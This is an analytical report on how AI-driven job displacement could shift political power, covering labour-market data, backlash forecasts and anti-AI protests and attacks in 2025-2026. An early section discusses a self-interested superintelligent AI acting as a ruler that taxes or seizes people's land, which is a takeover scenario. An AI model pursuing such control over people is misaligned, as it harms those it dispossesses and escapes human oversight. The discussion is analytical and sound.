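The dispute weakens any claim that a government which stops taxing workers will become a dictatorship. If Andersen and Ross are right, much depends on whether the state or private companies receive the profits from AI. The oil evidence is of little use in judging the rest of the argument, because oil replaces a government's income but not its soldiers, nurses or engineers, and no government has yet been able to do without all of them.

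### Whether a selfish ruler would leave people something

The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that even a superintelligent AI with no concern for people might treat them tolerably. His reasoning comes from earlier work on human rulers, so it also applies to a human elite. A ruler who takes everything leaves people no reason to produce more, so a patient ruler would rather tax them every year.

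Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler can get 100 this year and 10 in each later year by seizing everything, or 40 every year by taxing. A ruler that taxes gives up 60 now to gain 30 a year afterwards. It will prefer to tax if it values income next year at least two-thirds as much as income now. A machine that expects to last for centuries might well be patient enough to tax.

Thompson adds that people could move to the territory of a rival AI, which would benefit from attracting them. Even under a ruler with no long-term interest in them, people could refuse to produce more than they needed until it paid in advance. The worst outcome would require a ruler that people could not punish, escape, or persuade to think ahead.

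All of this assumes that people still produce something worth taking. Thompson relies on comparative advantage to argue that they will, since a superintelligence might have better things to do than mine zinc. But comparative advantage did not keep horses in work once their upkeep cost more than their work was worth. If people produced nothing the ruler wanted, a yearly tax would bring in nothing, and even a patient ruler would gain more by seizing their land. Nor would it matter if they refused to work. Leaving would also become harder because, as Drago and Laine point out, countries admit immigrants mainly for their work. Thompson therefore gives good reasons to expect restraint only while people remain useful.

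### Living on property and legal rights

People may not need to be useful if they own things. Pensioners live on savings, shares and state payments, and the law protects them even though almost anyone could overpower them. On this view, everyone could live like that in an automated economy. Each of us is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, and few of us worry that other people will band together to rob us.

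The law protects pensioners partly because the judges and police officers who enforce it have homes and savings of their own. A machine that enforced property law would do so because its owners wanted it to. Those owners might well want secure property rights among themselves but might not extend them to everyone. Carvalho considers the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent for the worst outcome of AI. Colonists often had elaborate property laws, but these did little to protect the people whose land they wanted.

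Even if the law held, people's share of the economy could shrink. Suppose people own half of all capital and earn 3% a year on it, while AI systems control the other half and earn 10%, and both reinvest all their earnings. After 30 years people would be 2.4 times as rich as before but would own only about 12% of the total. If land and energy had become scarce by then, people's money might buy less of what they needed. People could avoid this by owning shares in the fast-growing companies, provided they had money to invest, ordinary investors could buy the shares, and the companies paid out their profits.

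Some people doubt that having a smaller share of power would be a loss, since many aristocrats went on living very well after losing much of their power during the Industrial Revolution. But that power went to other people, whereas with advanced AI, people in general would lose power.

Inertia may be the best support for the property argument. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that the most likely way to avoid disempowerment is for every powerful group to have a reason to keep the present system going, as they do now with pensioners. Banks, courts and companies would all suffer if property became insecure, and this could protect people for a long time. It would protect them less if these institutions also came to rely on machines and no longer needed ordinary customers.

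### Votes without work

The right to vote does not depend on having a job. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes special corporations to make AI agents legally accountable, and considers the objection that these corporations would gradually take power from people. It answers that people will still be able to vote for representatives and regulate AI.

That is a serious answer, particularly during the transition, when the army and the civil service are still human and voters could decide who controls the machines. Elections also help people to coordinate, because everyone learns the result at the same time and can see whether the government respects it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, the vote is more valuable than a promise of money because it is more durable.

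But the same theory explains how votes can lose their effect. Acemoglu distinguishes the power people have by law from the power they have in practice, for example through money or the ability to organise. In one of his models, a small elite responds to democracy by spending more on lobbying and other kinds of influence, exactly enough to cancel out the citizens' new advantage. Workers then face the same chance of bad economic rules as they did without the vote. A smaller elite has more influence because each member gains more from the spending, so the problem would get worse if a few companies owned most of the machines.

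This result is a warning rather than a forecast, because it assumes that the elite can buy influence as easily in a democracy as in a dictatorship. When Acemoglu limits the elite's influence under democracy in the model, elections matter, and democracy can become permanent under some conditions. Rules on political money and media ownership might therefore become more important if people's work gave them less bargaining power.

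Governments would also have to carry out what people voted for. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, to draft those laws and even to explain existing ones. Elections could continue while the winners understood less and less of what they were approving. At worst, a government could lose an election and refuse to leave. Today it would need soldiers, tax collectors and electricity workers to cooperate, and some of them probably wouldn't.

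### AI that works for citizens

AI could also strengthen the people it displaces. Drago and Laine want AI systems that serve their individual users, so that ordinary people share in the power the technology creates. Such a system might read a thousand-page bill overnight, find the clause that harms tenants, and put its user in touch with others who would lose their homes. In Acemoglu's model, people can threaten the elite only when they organise, so cheap and trustworthy help with organising would increase their leverage.

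Tenants who know about a bad clause may still be unable to get it removed. Every tenant's assistant might write an excellent objection, and the housing ministry's AI might reply just as well to each, without the ministry changing anything. Personal assistants would also compete with the systems of governments and large companies, which would probably have far more computing power.

Most people also would not own the computers that ran their assistants. Carvalho warns that a few AI companies might be able to launch the equivalent of a national strike by refusing a country access to systems it depended on. The ability to stop an economy would then have passed from workers to the companies that ran the machines.

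## Jobs lost to AI so far, and forecasts of the political response

By December 2026, researchers had found that employers were hiring fewer young people for some of the office jobs AI can do, but nobody had found a wave of lay-offs across the economy. Far more people feared losing work to AI than had lost it. Forecasters of the political response therefore have to guess both how much displacement is coming and how people will react to it. Most of the evidence and all of the main forecasts come from the United States or focus on it.

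### Fewer jobs for beginners

The best evidence of displacement comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers each month up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do, then compares workers of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

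Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11%, while the number in the other three-fifths rose by about 10%. For every 100 young workers the exposed occupations had at the start, they had 89 at the end, about 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown at the same rate as the others. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations.

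Older workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly stopped hiring beginners rather than dismissing staff. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can more easily replace what people learn from textbooks than what they learn from experience.

They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the ADP data. But the gap had widened from 15% in July 2025, long after interest rates peaked, so high borrowing costs do not explain it well.

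Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no similar trouble in a national household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 had not jumped compared with earlier summers, and it had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this wider measure had not risen significantly either.

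Both findings could be true. If a graduate who cannot get work as a programmer takes a job in a shop, the exposed occupation loses a young worker but unemployment stays the same. She may well feel displaced, though she is not counted as unemployed.

### Little change in the economy as a whole

The Budget Lab at Yale University has been looking for wider effects since 2025. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes its first report, which measured how the mix of occupations changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Large-scale automation should have reduced the number of people in the most exposed jobs, but the labour market was broadly stable. Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* adds that people from exposed occupations were not staying unemployed longer than before. The lab's October 2026 update still found no link between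 AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

The lab's method would miss some of what the payroll study found, because the number of accountants does not change if a company hires an experienced accountant instead of a new graduate.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States had 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The fall is better evidence than the shortfall, which assumes that the earlier growth would have lasted. The report acknowledges that higher interest rates and heavy hiring during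 the pandemic may explain some of the missing jobs.

American employers gave AI as a reason for 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, according to a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas cited in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026). That was about a fifth of all announced cuts, but less than 0.1% of American jobs. Employers may exaggerate AI's role because AI sounds better to investors than weak sales. The count also leaves out people companies decided not to hire.

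Economists at Goldman Sachs concluded in November that AI had not yet caused a wave of lay-offs. They expected employers to hire and fire few people through 2027, and AI to displace more people in later years. They also warned that the full effect might not appear until a recession. In past recessions, especially those that followed a productivity boom, employers cut routine jobs sharply and never restored them.

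### What a slow job market does to bargaining power

American unemployment fell to only 4.0% in November 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that it fell because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. People leave the labour force for many reasons, including retirement, so none of this is clear evidence of displacement by AI.

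One economist called the November figures "awesomely strong", since most people who wanted a job had one. But hourly wages had risen by 3% in a year while prices had risen by 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than it had a year earlier. Wages normally do better than that when workers have strong bargaining power.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argued in an essay quoted by Irwin and Brown that "tighter job markets give workers options". When companies neither hire nor fire, workers keep their jobs but have fewer others to move to. In Hirschman's terms, a hiring freeze weakens both exit and voice before anyone has lost a job.

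### More fear than job losses

A Reuters/Ipsos poll from August 2025, cited by Briefly, found that 71% of Americans feared permanent job losses from AI. In an October 2026 report by TIAA, a company that manages retirement savings, 40% of those surveyed considered AI in the workplace a threat to their retirement plans, as did 51% of Generation Z, the youngest adults. The TIAA figure may be lower partly because the question was about people's own retirement rather than job losses in general.

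People can reasonably fear something that has not happened yet, and the companies that build AI have encouraged these fears. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant impact from AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). The two statements are compatible because Amodei was describing the future, but a voter who hears only his warning may feel displaced already.

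### Hall's two-point threshold

In Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (May 2026), the political economist Andrew Hall argued that Americans were anxious about AI but had not yet begun a backlash. He counts something as a backlash only if people demand concrete, punitive policies. In a recent Fox News poll, at most 1% of respondents named AI as the country's most important issue. State legislators were proposing modest rules on matters such as worker monitoring and automated hiring, and he found no bill designed for mass displacement.

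Hall predicts that the backlash will start if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. A two-point rise from November's rate would bring unemployment to about 6%, with roughly 3.4 million more people out of work.

Hall bases the threshold on elections. Recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment reduces the vote share of the president's party by about one point. A loss of two points would have been enough to defeat Donald Trump in 2024, so politicians could not ignore a two-point rise in unemployment. Hall admits that the threshold is arbitrary, and the same arithmetic would justify a lower one. Trump won Pennsylvania by about 1.7 points, and Michigan and Wisconsin by less. If one voter in a hundred had switched from him to Kamala Harris, his margin would have shrunk by two points, and he would have lost all three states and the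 presidency.

Voters could also turn against the president without turning against AI. They often punish governments for recessions without demanding anything about technology, so the forecast depends mostly on whom they blame. Workers who lost out to robots often blamed trade and immigration. AI companies might find it harder to escape blame, because their leaders have spent years saying that job losses are coming.

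The unemployment rate may be the wrong measure, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey that Hall cites, economists expected that if AI progressed rapidly, unemployment would be only 6% in 2030 and 2050, but their forecasts for the share of people in the labour force in 2050 ranged from roughly 45% to 65%. Near the bottom of that range, most of the people counted would have no job, yet unemployment might only just have reached Hall's threshold.

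### Losing work during a boom

Hall thinks the politics would be unfamiliar because the economy might be growing quickly while people lost their jobs. In a normal recession, the rich lose money too. He argues that the New Deal, the American reforms of the 1930s, was possible partly because the Great Depression hurt the financial elite along with farmers and the unemployed. In an AI boom, displaced workers would see other people getting richer from the technology that replaced them. He expects them to be angry at being shut out, and thinks they might stop the boom.

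He finds no modern American precedent on this scale. Factory closures caused by Chinese imports were similar but much smaller. The nearest comparison is the Industrial Revolution, when countries went through most of a century and several revolutions before reaching a workable settlement. The estimates behind his threshold come mostly from periods when unemployment rose as growth slowed, so they may not apply to a boom. Growth could soften the reaction by giving the government more to spend, or sharpen it by making the inequality more obvious.

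The reaction would probably spread well beyond people who had lost their jobs. Hall cites the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1973 that recessions change the votes of far more people than they put out of work. Later research suggests that voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves. A plumber whose own job is safe from AI may still vote with AI in mind if their daughter has a degree but no job offers.

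### A backlash with low unemployment

Events since May have only partly supported Hall. Unemployment has not risen by two points, but hostility to AI has still turned into concrete demands. By August, candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). In November, voters opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Hall had listed data centre bans among the bad policies that populists might adopt, so by his own definition some kind of backlash had begun.

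His essay anticipates this objection and suggests that people may oppose data centres for the same reasons they oppose other large building projects near their homes. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) instead treats the local disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about jobs and daily life. The ballots don't show which explanation is right, because someone worried about her electricity bill and someone worried about his job can cast the same vote. But local inconvenience cannot easily explain a Wall Street Journal poll from September. Krugman's *One More Reason Americans Hate AI* (2026) reports that only 28% of Americans wanted AI to go full speed ahead, and everyone else wanted to slow or stop it.

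In May, Saunders replied to Hall in *AIPolitics 15* that a cultural and political backlash had already arrived, though one driven by unemployment had not. That has held up better than Hall's claim that the real backlash would not come until jobs were lost. Whether a two-point rise in unemployment would produce a much bigger reaction remains untested. A recession could also raise unemployment by that much for ordinary reasons, and people would then argue about whether AI was to blame.

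Saunders also takes seriously the possibility that a backlash over job losses will never come. He cites the economist Alex Imas, who expects that as AI makes many things cheaper, people will spend more on services they value because a person provides them, such as care and mentoring. If those services grew fast enough, displaced workers could find jobs in them. As with concerts and sermons, this depends on customers having money to spend.

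### Turchin's surplus graduates

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, expects the danger to come from educated people in particular. He argues that poor and angry people rarely make a revolution by themselves, because they lack leaders and organisation. They become dangerous to a government when joined by a "counter-elite" of ambitious people whom the existing elite has shut out.

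His theory combines two trends. Popular immiseration means that most people's living standards stagnate or fall. Elite overproduction means that far more people want elite positions than there are positions to fill. If 1,000 qualified people compete for 500 such posts, 500 fail. If AI then removes 200 of the posts, 700 of the same 1,000 fail. Those who fail have the education and contacts to organise a movement, and they share a grievance with people much poorer than themselves.

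In Turchin's account, horses disappeared from farms without trouble because they had no social power. American men without degrees had some power, and did better than the horses but worse than other groups. They expressed their discontent mostly by voting for politicians such as Trump. Graduates have more power than these men, so Turchin expects replacing them to be much more destabilising.

Turchin worries most about lawyers. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law, though so did many peaceful politicians. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. Starting salaries had split, with about a quarter of new lawyers earning around $190,000, about half earning around $60,000, and almost nobody in between. Many in the lower group owed at least $160,000 for their education. Turchin cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that machines could do 44% of legal work, and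 he fears that AI will create a large number of talented people with debts and no prospects.

### How well the theory has done

In 2010 Turchin predicted that the United States would become more unstable in the 2020s. Critics asked for a measurable prediction, so in 2017 he predicted more than 100 violent political events in a five-year period. *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction* reports that the latest five-year count had just passed 100. Turchin deserves credit for publishing a number in advance, which few forecasters of unrest have done.

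The result supports Turchin's forecast more than his explanation. The count comes from his own database, and population growth would raise it somewhat even if individuals became no more violent. More importantly, he found that individuals acting alone had caused most of the recent violence, whereas his theory is about organised groups led by frustrated elites. He was roughly right about the amount of violence, but the result doesn't show that a counter-elite was behind it.

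Readers raised other objections in the comments on Turchin's essay. One complained that the data on lawyers' pay were more than a decade old. Turchin replied that lawyers were still split into two pay groups, and that the well-paid group now earned more but was shrinking. Peter Mott pointed out that the number of young adults was no longer growing, and that nobody was offering the discontented a story about a better future. Turchin accepted the first point but considered age structure a lesser cause of instability.

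Mott's second point is harder to answer. He quoted Jack Goldstone, whose research on revolutions Turchin builds on, as admitting that he had understated ideology as a cause. Goldstone now thinks hardship leaves people divided unless they also share a sense of injustice and a convincing account of how to end it. Marienthal had plenty of hardship and an organised socialist party, but most of its people withdrew from politics. Resentment of AI billionaires could give Americans a shared sense of injustice, but they have not yet agreed on how to end it.

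The employment data so far give Turchin only limited support. Young people are finding fewer jobs in occupations exposed to AI, but graduate unemployment has not clearly risen. Graduates who feel replaceable are somewhat more likely to vote for the populist right, which is a much milder response than revolution.

### From surplus graduates to civil war

*Could Artificial General Intelligence Adoption Start a Civil War in America?* (2025), an essay by the defence researcher Timothy Heath in Small Wars Journal, applies Turchin's theory to AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence across most tasks. Heath argues that if such systems replaced large numbers of professionals, some of them would turn against the leaders who had allowed it and find supporters among workers whose prospects had stagnated since the 1970s. In his account, an attempt to suppress the resulting insurrection could start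 a civil war.

The essay reports that about 75% of past societies with both immiseration and elite overproduction suffered some form of political collapse. This doesn't mean an American civil war is 75% likely, because collapse includes revolutions and other upheavals, and the figure depends on which societies the researchers counted as having both conditions. Historians also tend to notice a surplus of frustrated nobles or graduates when it ended in disaster, so societies that had a surplus but stayed stable may be missing from the data.

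Heath sees few solutions. Generous public services would reduce the number of people a counter-elite could recruit, but the rich have usually blocked the taxes needed to pay for them. China has restricted access to academic education, which angered many parents and would be harder to impose in a democracy. Governments could also create jobs for graduates, but this might encourage even more people to seek elite careers.

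His discussion of democracies includes a more plausible danger than open war, which is that rival elites may use courts, agencies and election rules to keep each other out of power. A country could lose much of its democracy this way without violence.

### Turning unrest into a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred hope to put the same anger to use. They think humanity's survival may require a long-lasting international ban on research into advanced AI, and that people will not support one until AI has visibly harmed them. Other philosophers had proposed waiting for an AI accident and using the alarm to win support. Sterri and Skjelbred object that an accident might be too small to matter or too large to survive, and that companies could dismiss it as a fault they had fixed. Mass unemployment would be harder to explain away. They expect events to unfold roughly as follows:

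1. AI replaces many workers quickly, or convinces them that it soon will.
2. Workers in different trades and countries recognise a common cause and become angry.
3. Unions organise them, and small businesses and other employers who also stand to lose join in.
4. Activists concerned about AI's dangers help turn the anger into a demand for a ban.
5. Governments sign an international agreement and enforce it for as long as necessary.

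The second step already looks doubtful because it needs a sudden shock. The decline in hiring that researchers have measured so far is gradual and spread over thousands of employers, and a graduate who gets no interviews has no former colleagues to organise with. But a common cause may not require mass unemployment. In September 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, gave the main speeches at a conference that demanded a stop to AI. The Mining Journal's *The rise of AI populism* (2026) reports that they cited both jobs and human survival.

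Winning a worldwide ban would be much harder than forming a coalition. Many workers live in countries that do not allow independent unions, and a government that expected an advantage from AI could refuse to sign. A ban that saved people's jobs might also lose support, because the anger that had produced it would fade while investors would still have a reason to want it lifted.

### The ethics of relying on hardship

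If anger is needed, policies that soften the blow of automation get in the way. In the short run, activists might have to support faster automation and oppose unemployment protections or a basic income. The proposal states this uncomfortable implication openly: "workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion".

Sterri and Skjelbred call this ethically dubious but better than allowing accidents. They argue that societies normally let companies replace workers with machines because automation benefits nearly everyone in the long run. This defence does not fit the plan very well, because the long-run benefits are supposed to justify the harm, but activists would be encouraging the harm to stop the technology from advancing. A bookkeeper who lost her job would be harmed for the sake of a political campaign that nobody had asked her to join.

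The plan also requires secrecy, or something close to it, because workers would be unlikely to follow people who had helped put them out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore imagine some activists speeding up automation while others build the coalition, and they leave open whether this could stay secret. They admit that the unrest might provoke an authoritarian backlash, start conflicts between countries, or increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. Activists could avoid the worst of these ethical problems by organising people who were already angry, without making anyone's situation worse.

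### Whether the anger would come too late

Sterri and Skjelbred consider the objection that AI could become dangerous before it replaces enough workers to cause a revolt. They answer that automation should come first, because AI is so expensive to develop that investors will demand profitable products along the way. Events in 2026 count against this answer, since investors have evidently been willing to pay in advance. Krugman describes trillions of dollars of spending on AI, yet there is still no general displacement of workers.

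Another objection, which they do not discuss, is that workers might lose their bargaining power before they became angry enough to use it. This would be a serious problem if the movement did not start until most people had lost their jobs, but much less of one at Hall's threshold, when about 94% of the labour force would still be working. Lorry drivers, nurses and electricity workers could strike on behalf of displaced office workers if they saw the dispute as their own.

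The best time to demand a ban would therefore be when enough people are alarmed but employers still need the remaining workers. Policies that helped displaced workers might lengthen that period, because unions with money and members can hold out longer than desperate individuals. This is another reason to doubt that making people suffer would help.

### Who would end up in control

If Hall is right, ordinary people would still have some control, because politicians would respond to losing votes. He argues that lasting social reforms have come from pressure by the people who needed them, as when strikes and radical rivals pushed Franklin Roosevelt towards the New Deal. But a change of governing party might not change who controls AI. The voters who reacted to robots helped elect new governments, but companies kept installing robots.

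A victory for Turchin's counter-elite would transfer power from one educated minority to another. The new leaders might give their followers a real say, but they would have strong personal reasons to take the vacant positions themselves. If the counter-elite lost, the government might keep the emergency powers it had used to defeat them. Turchin does not think either outcome is certain. When a reader asked whether reformers could still win lawfully, he pointed to the American reforms of the early twentieth century and the New Deal.

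Only Sterri and Skjelbred's ban would directly give people back control over the technology. It would require governments to monitor powerful computers for decades, and citizens would need some way to control whoever did the monitoring. If the unrest brought a dictator to power instead, people would lose their say over both the government and AI.

Cameron describes a less dramatic scenario, from an analysis by Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, in which regulation and public distrust slow the adoption of AI enough to keep its effects on jobs manageable. People would keep most of their bargaining power because of many small obstacles, such as licensing rules and customers who insist on speaking to a person. But those obstacles would have to last, and each gives some company a reason to look for a way around it.

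## Protest, votes and violence against AI, 2025 and 2026

Americans acted against AI before there was mass unemployment. In 2025 and 2026 they organised local campaigns and voted against new data centres, and a few people turned to violence. Fear of losing work was one reason for the opposition, but concerns about electricity and water and distrust of large companies seem to have mattered more in local disputes. The man accused of the best-known attack wrote about human extinction rather than jobs.

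### Local campaigns against data centres

Someone who dislikes AI can do little about a program running on a distant computer, but a data centre needs land, permission to build and a connection to the electricity grid. Each of these usually depends on a council, regulator or utility that residents can pressure.

Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, tracks opposition to data centers in the United States. It identified 142 local groups in 24 states, and estimated that opposition blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. It estimated that another $98 billion was blocked or delayed from March to June 2025.

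The opposition was clearly growing, but the sums only roughly measure what it achieved. One very large project can dominate a quarter's total. Companies often later build the projects that were delayed, and problems with financing or power supply may have contributed to the delays alongside local opposition.

By the autumn of 2026, data centres were an issue in state and local elections. Protesters demonstrated at the Pennsylvania Capitol in October, and Cameron reports that some candidates who had supported new data centres struggled with voters. According to J.P. Morgan Asset Management, 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November went against development. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at the firm, concluded that voters had rejected the expansion of AI infrastructure.

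The result is lopsided enough to matter to local politicians, but it is not a fair sample of American opinion, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where residents have already organised against a project. Counties that wanted the tax revenue from a data centre had little reason to hold a vote.

### Electricity, water and jobs

A data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills even if it pays for all the electricity it uses, because households may have to pay for some of the power lines and generators built to serve it. Suppose this equipment costs $60 million a year and the utility also supplies 500,000 households. If the regulator lets the utility recover half the cost from households, each pays an extra $60 a year. If the data centre has to pay the whole cost, household bills stay the same. The question of who pays for new equipment arises wherever a large customer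 joins the grid.

Data centres worldwide used about 460 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2022, and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology projected that they might use 1,050 by the end of 2026. In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, they account for up to 26% of electricity use. Many also need water for cooling. The United Nations Environment Programme has estimated that AI infrastructure may soon use six times as much water as Denmark. For any particular town, global totals matter less than how much water the local supply can spare.

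Cameron describes the disputes as a proxy for broader worries about the cost of living, and also says fears about employment helped fuel opposition to AI. The best evidence for the role of jobs comes from what people write online. The Soufan Center (2025), a research group that studies security threats, found that calls to destroy data centres before they destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in discussions hostile to data centres. It suggested that what people believe AI is doing to jobs (felt displacement) may matter more than what it is actually doing.

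In a later analysis, The Soufan Center (2026) traced the opposition to economic, environmental and quality-of-life concerns, and to a broader anger at corporations. People complained that companies and governments did not care how AI affected human lives, and that nobody had asked the public before introducing it. They also feared that wealth would become more concentrated.

Online comments are a poor guide to why a county voted as it did, because the people who write them feel unusually strongly and many may live nowhere near a proposed data centre. Jobs may also not have been the main concern in most local campaigns. An AI system can replace a bookkeeper in Indiana just as well from a data centre in Texas as from one in Indiana, so somebody worried only about work should object to both, while somebody worried about water should object only to the nearer one. Most campaigns have opposed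 projects close to home, which fits a concern about water better, although people may be campaigning where they have a vote.

### What the polls asked

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities in both parties chose "too fast". People can give that answer for different reasons, such as worry about faked videos or about their salaries, and can still want AI development to continue.

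Many people still expressed hostility to AI when questions were worded more strongly. Most people in the Blue Rose survey, for example, said they would push a button to stop AI, though they did not have to consider which medicines or services they might lose. When pollsters asked people to name the country's most important problem, hardly anyone chose AI. Most Americans seem to have had an unfavourable opinion of AI that did not decide their vote until a local project brought the subject to their attention.

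An NBC poll from March 2026 may help explain motives. AI's net favourability, the percentage of people with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one, was +2 among men over 50, but −41 among women under 50 and −44 among adults under 35. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada who studies terrorism, thinks these differences follow people's exposure to displacement.

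That is plausible for the youngest group, since employers have cut back on hiring beginners in occupations exposed to AI, while many men over 50 can expect to retire before it reaches their jobs. But younger and older Americans also differ in their politics, social media use and trust in big companies. A poll comparing people of the same age in safe and threatened jobs would test this better.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

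Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set an outer gate on fire. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. The authorities allege that he travelled to the city to kill Altman, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

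The writings that investigators attribute to him are about extinction. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* reports that he described AI as a danger to humanity and warned of "impending extinction". He worked part-time at a pizzeria and attended community college, but nothing in the published accounts of his writings indicates that he was one of the young people whose job prospects AI had hurt.

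His state of mind makes any explanation uncertain. His parents said he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. His lawyer told reporters that he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Illness might explain why he acted when millions of people with similar fears did not, but not why he feared AI in particular, which many researchers and some heads of AI companies have described as a possible threat to human survival.

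Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and also faces federal charges. Courthouse News reports that Judge Kenneth Wine refused to release him before trial, accepting that he might be seriously mentally ill but putting public safety first. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police thought he might have had help and were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf. On 8 July the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial. The court had not yet tested the allegations.

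Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two other people over a shot allegedly fired towards the same house. Police suspected them of negligently discharging a gun, a much less serious accusation than an attempted attack.

### Other cases in the United States

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, somebody fired 13 shots into the house of Ron Gibson, a member of the city-county council in Indianapolis. Gibson found a note under his doormat that read "No Data Centers". Less than a week earlier he had supported a data centre in his district, where residents were already protesting about its effects on the environment and the neighbourhood. The note and the timing suggest that the data centre was the motive, and neither suggests that the gunman was worried about work.

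In June the authorities foiled a plan to attack a martial arts event at the White House. The Department of Justice said that opposition to AI data centres was one of several motives (The National, 2026), so the plot is weak evidence about that opposition.

The case most like a traditional labour dispute had nothing to do with AI. In April a fire destroyed much of a warehouse in Ontario, California, causing an estimated $500 million of damage. Federal prosecutors accuse a man who worked there of starting it while filming himself complaining about his pay. As they describe it, his grievance was that his employer needed his work and paid too little for it. Veilleux-Lepage speculates that the case could be a model for future attacks, because warehouse work is easy to automate and another worker with the same grievance might blame machines.

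### Sabotage in Europe

European attackers have been more organised and have explained themselves at greater length. Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, a survey of recent anti-technology violence, describes several cases between November 2025 and April 2026:

- In November, anarchists set fire to a building site for an AI data centre at Meudon, near Paris. They accused its owner of complicity in mass surveillance and in the war in Gaza.
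- In January, an attack on power cables in Berlin cut off 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network that has claimed at least 13 attacks since 2011, said it was opposing fossil fuels and the electricity demands of AI.
- In early April, Italian police arrested a 26-year-old man in Rome on suspicion of preparing attacks inspired by Theodore Kaczynski. He ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and called for the destruction of modern technological society.
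- A few days later, anarchists used incendiary devices at a university building site in Pisa and at electrical installations in central France. They objected to links between research and war.

None of these people gave lost jobs as their reason. This may be partly because anarchist groups were attacking technology companies long before modern AI and have their own established ideas about the state, war and nature. Their attacks can also hurt the people they claim to defend, such as the Berlin households that lost their electricity and had as little say over the attack as over the data centres.

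During protests in Nepal in 2025 that had little to do with AI, demonstrators set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country. The Soufan Center links the protests to corruption, inequality and high youth unemployment. It notes that the building was not an AI data centre, but thinks data centres could become symbols if people come to blame AI for unemployment.

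Lubrano concludes that violence against technology is becoming more common, but says that no comprehensive database of it exists because existing records list the attacks under headings such as "anarchist" or "right-wing". Without one, it is hard to tell an increase in attacks from an increase in attention. Left-wing and anarchist groups were responsible for 46% of the terrorist attacks Europol recorded in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, but those attacks had many different motives, so the figures do not show whether violence against technology is increasing.

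### When nobody seems to have made the decision

Lubrano divides the grievances behind anti-technology violence into three kinds. Material grievances concern lost work, exploitation and inequality. Ontological grievances concern alienation and the feeling that machines are taking away people's identity and ability to act for themselves. Existential grievances arise when people see technology as a threat to humanity, nature or civilisation.

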